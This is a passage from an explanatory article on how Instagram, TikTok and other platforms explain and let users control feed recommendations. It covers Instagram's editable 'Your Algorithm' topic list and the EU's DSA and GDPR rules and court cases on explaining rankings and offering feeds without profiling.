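The 2% is the least worrying of these figures. When a platform removes a post, it applies a rule, and the person who posted it can argue that the platform misapplied the rule. But no rule entitles a post to third place in somebody's feed, so a user who dislikes the order needs an effective way to correct it more than she needs an appeal. The shortage of records matters more, because a user who reads that a post is "based on your activity" can't check this without knowing which activity.

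The cues also gave users few ways to make corrections. Of the 210 cues, 55% gave users nothing to do, 29% let them act on a single item, for instance by hiding it, and 11% let them change a preference. Only 9% stated the scope or duration of a choice. Guo and Wei warn that buttons such as "see less" risk becoming "ritual actions" if people can't anticipate the consequences. For example, TikTok's "Not interested" button reduced unwanted videos in tests, but users can't tell how long the effect will last.

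Instagram has one control that avoids this problem. People can "snooze" suggested posts for 30 days, according to Meta's *User Control*, a list of settings that the company updated in March 2026. Anyone who sees a suggested post during those 30 days knows that the setting has failed.

Reaching a cue took a median of two steps in menus, four in settings and five in documents. Two steps aren't many, and the Facebook users Haque and colleagues interviewed preferred to get explanations on request. But these medians count only the steps on the right path, which ordinary users can struggle to find, as Hsu and colleagues saw with Facebook's settings.

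The survey did not test whether the explanations were accurate or whether users understood them. It would count TikTok's "You commented on similar videos" as a reason even if the user had never commented. The percentages also give a label that people see every day the same weight as a help page that hardly anyone opens. Guo and Wei do not report separate figures for each app.

### Satisfied but doubtful

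Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the “Why”*, presented 120 people with imagined situations involving the explanations on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and asked how clear, useful and trustworthy the explanations were. People who knew more about algorithms rated them more favourably, and this knowledge made more difference than the platform or the style of the explanation.

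Alam and colleagues conclude that better design alone can't solve the problem and that users need to know enough to interpret what they read. That is plausible, since "popular in your country" means more to someone who knows that popularity is one factor among many. But the experiment could not assign knowledge to participants, so the more knowledgeable ones may have differed in other ways. They may also have been more confident rather than better informed, like the heavy Facebook users in the 2020 study of settings. And even a knowledgeable user can't learn a reason from an explanation if the platform has left it out.

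Participants were generally satisfied with the explanations, yet many doubted that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. This seems a sensible reaction to explanations that are useful but incomplete, though Alam and colleagues call it a paradox. It also complicates the reassurance hypothesis, because people can like an explanation without believing it is complete.

### A list of topics to edit

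Instagram's "Your Algorithm" departs from the usual pattern. It shows people some of the interests Instagram has inferred about them, lets them edit the list, and gives a reason for some of the resulting posts.

Instagram first tested the editable list of interests in October 2025 on Reels, its short videos, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026). The later dates come from Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), an announcement with later updates. The feature launched in the United States on 10 December 2025. It reached Explore, the page where people look for new posts, in April 2026 and the main feed on 10 June. By then it was available worldwide in English.

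A user opens the list by tapping an icon of two lines with hearts in the corner of Reels or Explore. At the top is an AI-written summary of her interests. She can then do three things:

- ask for more or less of a topic
- type in a new topic
- remove a topic that doesn't suit her

A change that a user makes in one part of the app applies to the feed, Reels and Explore. She can also post the summary to her Story, where her followers will see it.

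When a post appears in the feed because of one of these interests, Instagram says it adds a label such as "From Running". Tapping the label brings up related posts or lets the user update her preferences. The label is a post-hoc explanation that appears beside the content and has a control attached. Only 9% of the cues in Guo and Wei's survey both appeared beside the content and let users act on them.

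Instagram's list is closer to a proactive explanation. With TikTok's "Not interested" button, a man who wants to avoid betting videos has to come across one first. On Instagram, he can find betting in his list and remove it before the next video appears. But he can't preview the result, which MovieLens users could do when they adjusted popularity.

The test version of Instagram's list showed topics under the heading "What you want to see more of", according to PhilSTAR Life, a Philippine lifestyle site. The software had inferred these topics from what people did in the app. Someone who keeps watching videos he would rather avoid might be puzzled to find their topic there, because the heading presents what he habitually watches as what he wants to see.

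### How the software names a topic

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the idea in a June 2026 post, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. Ranking systems have long represented each post as a set of coordinates, so that similar posts are close together. A photograph of an actor's outfit might be near a video about menswear by the actor's stylist. People couldn't read these coordinates, but language models can now give a cluster of posts a name, such as "men's fashion".

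This makes the list post-hoc in method as well as useful in advance, because one model describes in words what other models have already computed as numbers. The name may not fit the whole cluster. Suppose a cluster of 100 posts has 60 about running, 25 about dieting and 15 about sports clothes. "Running" is the best short name. A user who gave up running after an injury, and who finds the dieting posts upsetting, removes the topic. If the software demotes the whole cluster, she also loses the posts about clothes, which she liked. If it demotes only posts that match the word, the dieting posts stay.

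Instagram's announcement doesn't explain what each topic covers. It also mentions no way to find out which likes or views put a topic on the list, so a user can remove "running" but may not know what to stop doing to keep it off. Tessa Lyons, a vice president of product at Instagram, told Good Morning America in *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature* (2025) that "if we get it wrong, you can remove those interests". That helps with mistakes the user can see, but Facebook's older list of interests for advertisers was incomplete, and nobody outside Meta knows whether this one leaves anything out.

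### More from the people I follow

The controls accept topics, but a user can't type in a request for more posts from the accounts she follows. Engadget put this limitation in the headline when the feature reached the main feed (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). In his June post, Mosseri acknowledged that people used to shape what they saw by choosing whom to follow, but that as recommendations took over the main feed, "that tool quietly stopped working". He said Instagram was working on accepting requests for people, moods and types of content.

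Meta's technical descriptions help explain why topics came first. Two systems fill the main feed. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes one that gathers posts from followed accounts, cuts them to about 700 with a lightweight model, scores about 500 and sorts them. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes the other, which chooses suggested posts from public content across the app. Topics are a natural way to choose among strangers' posts, but they are much less useful to someone who wants to see her sister's posts, whatever the subject.

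Meta updated both descriptions on 29 June 2026, nearly three weeks after "Your Algorithm" reached the feed, but neither lists it among the ways to customise what people see. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated a week earlier, lists it as "Tune Your Algorithm". Meta probably hadn't brought the other two fully up to date. Still, a reader of these pages couldn't tell whether editing a topic affects posts from the accounts she follows.

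She has other ways to see more of those accounts. Instagram gives priority in the main feed to accounts she marks as "Favorites", and its separate "Following" feed shows posts from accounts she follows, newest first. So the criticism applies to this tool, not to the whole app. But a user who opens something called "Your Algorithm" could reasonably expect to find all the main controls there.

### Fewer steps to the controls

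In late June Mosseri previewed several ways to bring the list closer to the content. He wanted it to become "something that feels central to your experience", according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). In one prototype, people pulled down the main feed to open the list. In others, they swiped up on a Reel or pressed a button underneath it to ask for more or fewer like it. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) also describes a plan to put topic controls between Reels. Mosseri warned that some of these ideas "might not work".

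These designs address the problem that Guo and Wei found, since more people should come across controls that take fewer steps to reach. However, the buttons under each Reel would help only after a person had seen an unwanted video, and the software would have to infer what she disliked about it, as with Pilot's "rarely show" button.

In the most popular comments under Mosseri's preview, users asked for something else. One wrote, "WE JUST WANT OUR ALGORITHM TO SHOW THE PPL WE FOLLOW." People who comment on posts by Instagram's head may not be typical users, but the request matches the limitation Bell had pointed out two weeks earlier.

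Meta brought "Your Algorithm" to Facebook's feed and Reels in October 2026 (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*).

### Does editing the list change the feed?

Meta says that editing the list changes what Instagram recommends. When the feature launched, the Meta executive Chris Cox called it "already ... quite powerful" for steering recommendations, as quoted in BetaNews' *Meta is giving all US Instagram users control over the Reels algorithm*. Instagram promised in its announcement that "your recommendations will adapt". Neither statement gives a figure for how much a feed changes or how long the change lasts.

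No independent test of either question was known as of early December 2026. Users therefore have to rely on Meta's claims and their own impressions, and experiments with placebo controls have shown that such impressions can be unreliable.

"Adapt" could mean almost anything. In the following invented example, a user has asked for less running, and the software subtracts a penalty from the score of every post on that topic:

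| Suggested post | Original score | With a penalty of 0.1 | With a penalty of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathon clip | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Bread recipe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Review of running shoes | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Jazz solo | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The smaller penalty leaves the order unchanged, while the larger one moves the two running posts to the bottom. In both cases, Meta could truthfully say that its software had taken the request into account.

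If the user watches the marathon clip to the end, the software may raise its predictions for similar posts until they outweigh the penalty. Meta's description of Explore lists dozens of predictions about what a person will watch, like, save or skip, and the signals it lists for them are mostly behaviour. It lists the topic control separately and doesn't explain what happens when a stated interest conflicts with an observed one. Adding a topic might also have little effect. Explore collects up to 1,500 posts and narrows them to 100 before the final ranking. If adding gardening only brought more gardening posts into the first group, they would still have to outrank the other posts on predicted engagement.

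Researchers could test this with the method Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok, if it can be adapted to Instagram. They would copy an account with a strong interest in running and remove the topic from half the copies. Then they would count the running posts in every feed for several weeks, while some of the accounts kept watching running posts. They would have to classify the posts themselves, because Instagram's "From Running" label could disappear from the feed while the running posts stayed.

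A strong effect, such as halving the share of running posts, would be easy to detect. But if removing the topic cut that share only from 20% of the feed to 17%, the researchers would need about 2,600 posts from each group to detect it. An ordinary user would probably not notice such a small change, and so couldn't complain about it or credit the setting for it.

The feature shows that a large platform can describe inferred interests in words and give people a way to object to them. This improves on a menu that offers a vague reason and no way to respond. It isn't yet evidence of effective control, and Meta has an interest in users feeling in control even if the list does little. Mosseri wrote that people feel uneasy when their experience seems to be "happening to them rather than being shaped by them". An editable list could relieve that unease whether or not it changes the feed.

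Meta also has a reason to limit how much control users get. Social Media Today pointed out that recommended Reels had been driving Instagram's gains in engagement, so people might use Reels less if they could overrule the recommendations. It added that Meta had little to fear, because most people wouldn't use the feature. Mosseri, however, wrote that giving people this power was in the company's business interest. Both could be right if a small number of dedicated users edit their lists and stay on Instagram because of it.

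### Turning recommendations off

A chronological feed of followed accounts gives users cruder control than a list of topics, but they can check for themselves whether it works. If a post comes from an account they don't follow, or an older post appears above a newer one, the setting isn't working.

Mosseri argues that people who switch to such a feed end up worse off. In September 2026, while Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off, he told reporters there that engagement can fall by as much as 50% and that satisfaction also drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). The fall in engagement is a weak objection. Instagram's software ranks posts partly by how likely people are to engage with them, so engagement should fall without ranking, and Constantin notes that the bill's supporters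 regard time spent on the platform as the harm. Satisfaction is a better measure, but the article gives no figure for it.

Mosseri's stronger objection is that chronological feeds fill up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. Suppose someone follows 50 friends who each post once a week and ten brands that each post five times a day. She gets about seven posts a day from friends and 50 from brands, so only about one post in eight comes from a friend. She can fix this by unfollowing brands, and she can at least predict what that will do.

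In December 2026 Instagram began letting teenagers in the United States choose a default feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order. Users aged 13 to 17 can apply this to their home feed, their Reels feed or both, and can still visit the recommended version, according to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026). The change is part of an $18 billion settlement that Meta reached in August with state attorneys general, who had accused it of failing to protect teenagers.

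*US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026) reports that American adults don't get the new option. They can open the "Following" feed from the home screen, but the ranked feed remains their default. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can also choose the chronological default, which gives the parent, but not necessarily the teenager, more control over the feed.

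## European law on explaining and changing rankings

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer everyone a feed that doesn't depend on profiling, whereas American teenagers got a chronological default because Meta settled with state attorneys general. The DSA also specifies what platforms must explain about their rankings, and when. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, adds a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, though probably not of most feeds.

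### Before and after a decision

In their 2017 paper on the GDPR, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi distinguished ex ante explanations, given before an automated decision, from ex post explanations, given after it. They also distinguished explaining how a system works from explaining why it reached a particular decision. They argued that an ex post explanation can do either, but an ex ante explanation can only describe the system because there is no decision to explain yet.

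A preview doesn't fit this scheme neatly. When the user of the three-post feed drags her slider, the software ranks specific posts before she has committed to anything. But EU law doesn't require previews, and the explanations it does require are easier to sort:

| Rule | Who gets the information | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Anyone who reads the terms and conditions | In advance | The main ranking criteria and how to change them |
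| DSA, Article 26 | The person who sees an ad | With the ad | Why it reached her and how to change that |
| DSA, Article 17 | The person whose post the platform restricts | By the time the restriction starts | What the platform did and which rule it applied |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | People whose data a company uses | Usually in advance | The logic of significant automated decisions |
| GDPR, Article 15 | A person who asks | Usually afterwards | The same, including how the company reached her result |

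### The main criteria and one alternative feed

Article 27 applies to all online platforms with recommender systems, except those run by the smallest companies. The text from the Council of the European Union requires these platforms to state the main parameters of their rankings in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

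The service with the three-post feed could probably comply with Article 27 by writing that it mostly shows people what they are likely to watch, because that keeps them interested, and that it gives less weight to followed accounts and recency. The article doesn't require it to disclose the weights themselves.

Platforms must also describe any options for changing the main parameters. If there are several, users must be able to switch at any time, and the switch must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the app where the ranking happens. A platform with only one way of ranking doesn't have to add a second.

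Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces Article 38, which closes this gap for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommender systems must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting her interests. If an app uses separate recommender systems for its main feed and its short videos, both therefore need such an option.

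In the three-post feed, predicted watching is the part of the ranking that uses profiling. Without it, the platform could sort by recency alone, which gives C, B, A, or show only followed accounts, which leaves only B. Article 38 seems to allow either, because it requires an option without profiling but doesn't set a standard for how useful that option has to be.

### Reasons for an ad or a demoted post

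Under Article 26, platforms must tell each person who sees an ad that it is an ad, on whose behalf it is shown and who paid for it. They must also give "meaningful information" about the main parameters used to decide who sees it and, where applicable, how to change them. That wording seems to cover the platform's predictions as well as the advertiser's choices. If so, a platform could not explain the shoe ad in the auction example just by saying that it was aimed at "adults in Germany".

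Article 39 offers some help to people whom an advertiser excludes. It requires the largest platforms to keep a public, searchable record of their ads. For each ad, the record must include the main parameters used to exclude groups as well as to target them, and the number of people reached.

Article 17 of the *Digital Services Act* requires a platform to give an author clear and specific reasons when it removes, hides or demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or against its terms. The platform must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automated tools and how to appeal. The author has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision on the complaint to software alone. The author can also go to an independent dispute body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform.

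A low ranking is not necessarily a demotion in this sense. Suppose two videos drop to the bottom of people's feeds, one because a filter flagged it as dangerous and the other because the software predicted that few people would watch it. The first creator should get a statement of reasons, but the second creator and the people whose feeds changed don't get one. The apps that Guo and Wei examined similarly offered far more ways to contest moderation than ranking.

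Article 25 prohibits platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A placebo slider in a real product would very likely break this rule. Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that the GDPR or the EU's consumer law on unfair commercial practices already covers, so some misleading settings may fall under those laws.

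### What a company must explain about an automated decision

The GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi took this to mean a general description of the system. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in a recital, part of the law's preamble, which is not binding by itself.

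The Court of Justice of the European Union read the law more generously in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, the information she got suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet added that it had given certain data about her equal weight, which didn't explain the refusal.

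An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that produced the same value. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to list scores it had calculated in the same way over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The EU court said a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how it reached the result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot refuse to explain because its system is complicated. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

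The phrase "actually applied" comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. If the Austrian court confirms that Dun & Bradstreet reported a good score but that a bad one led to the refusal, the company must also explain the difference. CK may still find it hard to verify a short explanation without the comparison scores that the expert wanted her to have. If a company says the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person affected may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with EU law.

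The judgment describes "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The 2017 paper's title is therefore out of date, but the distinctions the paper draws are still useful.

### Why most feeds probably fall outside

The right applies to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal effects or affect someone "similarly significantly". The GDPR gives as examples refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human involvement. Ranking one post above another is much less significant than either. A year of such rankings might affect someone's mood or politics, but the threshold applies to a single decision, and a feed is made up of thousands of trivial ones.

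Companies must give this information "at least" in cases that meet the threshold, so there is some room to argue that they must give it in other cases too. Users have a separate right to see the personal data a company holds about them, however minor the ranking.

A Dutch dispute shows that restrictions on social media accounts can sometimes count as automated decisions that must be explained under the GDPR. According to Pinsent Masons, X's automated system flagged a tweet by a user, Mekić, under its policy against child abuse. X then restricted his account without telling him, and he found out when other people said they couldn't find it. In 2024, IRIS reports, the Amsterdam District Court ordered X to explain the decision or pay a penalty of €4,000 a day. A day later, a separate ruling required X to compensate him for breaches of the DSA.

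In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give the user extensive access to his data (Digital Policy Alert, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*, 2026). X had cited trade secrets to withhold large parts of its internal moderation notes (ICTRecht, *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog*, 2026). But hiding someone's account over suspected child abuse material is far more serious than ranking a post low, so the case doesn't bring ordinary feeds within the right.

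### A feed choice that kept resetting

Facebook and Instagram already had a feed without profiling when Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court. But the apps went back to the profiled feed when users reopened them or moved between sections. Bits of Freedom (2025) also complained that Meta hid the option behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as their messages.

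In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). Talks with Meta failed, and in September Bits of Freedom brought an urgent case in Amsterdam, before the Dutch election on 29 October.

The District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October. It found that the non-profiled option was too hard to reach in several parts of the apps, and that the DSA did not allow Meta to keep undoing people's choice. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's view that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". The court also rejected the idea that people who move between sections have deliberately chosen to return to profiling.

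The Amsterdam court gave Meta two weeks to make Dutch users' choice of a no-profiling feed last and to make the option easier to find. The penalty for missing the deadline was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. But the court would not order labels such as "Profiled" or further disclosures about ranking parameters in this fast procedure, according to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*. The order therefore improved Dutch users' control over their feeds without giving them a better explanation of the ranking. Users can check whether their choice lasts by closing and reopening the app.

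Meta had argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. Fabbri concludes that the company did not intend to comply. The timing does look convenient, but Meta's complaint about the deadline had some merit. On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so Dutch voters still had the old feeds when they went to the polls. The court later acknowledged that the suspension implied the two-week deadline had been unrealistic. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though some 4% of users did not get them until mid-March.

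In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order against Meta on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. By the time of the judgment, Meta had stopped contesting the finding that it broke the DSA, though it still disagreed and said it would argue the point in full proceedings.

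Bits of Freedom lost on some points. It argued that Instagram's iPhone users would not realise that a small "v" beside "For You" led to another feed, but the court accepted that people recognise the symbol as a menu. Bits of Freedom also complained that people lose features when they leave the profiled feed. The judges did not consider this because no claim was attached to the complaint, so people can still lose those features even when their choice of feed is kept.

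In May 2026, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. No judgment was known as of early December. The order covers only the Netherlands, and Fabbri notes that a win for Meta could return Dutch users to the version used in the rest of the EU. He also asks whether people will use the new option. The rulings don't show whether they will, and the low use of settings in earlier studies is a reason to doubt it.

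### What the Commission pursued in 2026

The European Commission is the main enforcer of the DSA against the largest platforms. According to Fabbri, as of July 2026 it had not published an official interpretation of how easy switching feeds must be under Article 27. Most of its work on recommender systems in 2026 relied instead on Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services and take effective measures to reduce those risks.

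| 2026 | Company | Concern | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | X | Managing the risks of its recommender systems | Investigation extended |
| February | Shein | Includes the transparency of its recommender systems | Investigation opened |
| February | TikTok | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations | Preliminary finding |
| July | Meta | Addictive design on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding |
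| November | TikTok | Harmful sequences of similar videos | Preliminary finding |

The case against Shein, an online shop, is the only one in the table directly about transparency. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the extension of an investigation of X that began in 2023. In a separate matter, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok on advertising transparency in December 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*.

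The November finding concerns the "For You" feed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission objects to repeated recommendations of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Such a sequence could be harmful even if "You watched similar videos" accurately explained every recommendation in it.

The European Commission wants companies to change their products instead of relying on users to protect themselves. In its preliminary July finding on Meta, it called for autoplay and infinite scroll to be off by default and for a less "engagement-oriented" recommender system. Meta can still respond before any final decision.

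Ireland's regulator also opened inquiries into Facebook's and Instagram's recommender feeds in May 2026, and by July Meta was asking a court to halt them, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026).

### Who should check the ranking?

A duty to explain can leave the hardest part of oversight to users. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that transparency puts the burden on individuals to find information about a system, interpret it and work out what it means for them. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had raised a similar objection to the GDPR in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They argued that most people lack the time and expertise to use the rights it gives them, so a right to an explanation could make a system look accountable without making it so. They preferred duties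 on companies, such as assessing a system's risks before using it.

A user who read the reasons for 200 posts in her feed each day, at five seconds each, would spend almost 17 minutes on them and still couldn't compare her feed with anyone else's or check whether the reasons were true. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, point out that documentation doesn't necessarily allow independent oversight, and that audits can check whether a system does what the company says.

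Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to all relevant data. The audit covers the platforms' duties under Articles 27 and 38, among others. If the auditors' opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say what it will change or why it won't follow the recommendations.

The reply to the burden argument is that explanations for individuals can also help other people. A person given a specific reason can complain, and an organisation can combine many complaints into a case. The DSA makes this easier by requiring platforms to send their Article 17 statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. Researchers can look for patterns across many decisions there, even if a creator does not know whether her own demotion was unusual.

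The court cases only partly support this reply. CK could challenge Dun & Bradstreet because its explanation contradicted the refusal, and her case clarified the law for everyone in the EU. But an Austrian court had already ruled in her favour in 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the EU court answered in 2025. Mekić had no explanation to start from. Bits of Freedom's case shows what an organisation can achieve for users who would never sue, but it hardly depended on explanations, since anyone could see that the feed had reset.

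Individual explanations can also complement duties on companies. An auditor can determine whether a ranking uses the criteria in the terms and conditions, but a user can better judge whether a recommendation that looks sensible is wrong for her.

### Explaining a reader's whole news diet

*Know your algorithm* proposes a way to make explanations more useful without giving people more of them to read. News organisations and social media companies would explain how personalisation affects a user's overall mix of news and what part editorial values play in the algorithm. It argues that explanations of individual decisions are less useful here, as are counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result.

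A counterfactual explanation of a ranking depends on which other posts were available at the time, which makes the EU court's suggestion for credit profiles harder to apply to a feed. In the three-post feed, C would take first place if the prediction for A fell below 0.65. Without C, A would stay first until its prediction fell below about 0.56.

A monthly summary avoids the problem by describing many rankings at once. This invented example compares one reader's personalised page with the front page that the editors chose for everyone:

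| Subject | Share of the editors' front page | Share of her page |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 30% | 8% |
| Foreign news | 25% | 12% |
| Sport | 15% | 50% |
| Everything else | 30% | 30% |

Even if every sports story carried the accurate label "because you read about football", she wouldn't know how much politics she was missing. The summary shows her how much, but not which stories. It comes after the fact for last month's news, but in time for her to change what she sees next month.

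The service would have to choose carefully what to compare the reader's page with. Next to everything the service published, her page might look narrow simply because no front page has room for it all. The editors' page is a better baseline for showing what personalisation changed, but it reflects the editors' judgment of what matters, so readers also need to know about the editorial values. For example, if the software always keeps a place for the editors' top story, the service should say so. The reader may be happy for half her page to be about sport. If she isn't, she will need a control that changes the overall mix, which the Bluesky prototypes didn't offer.
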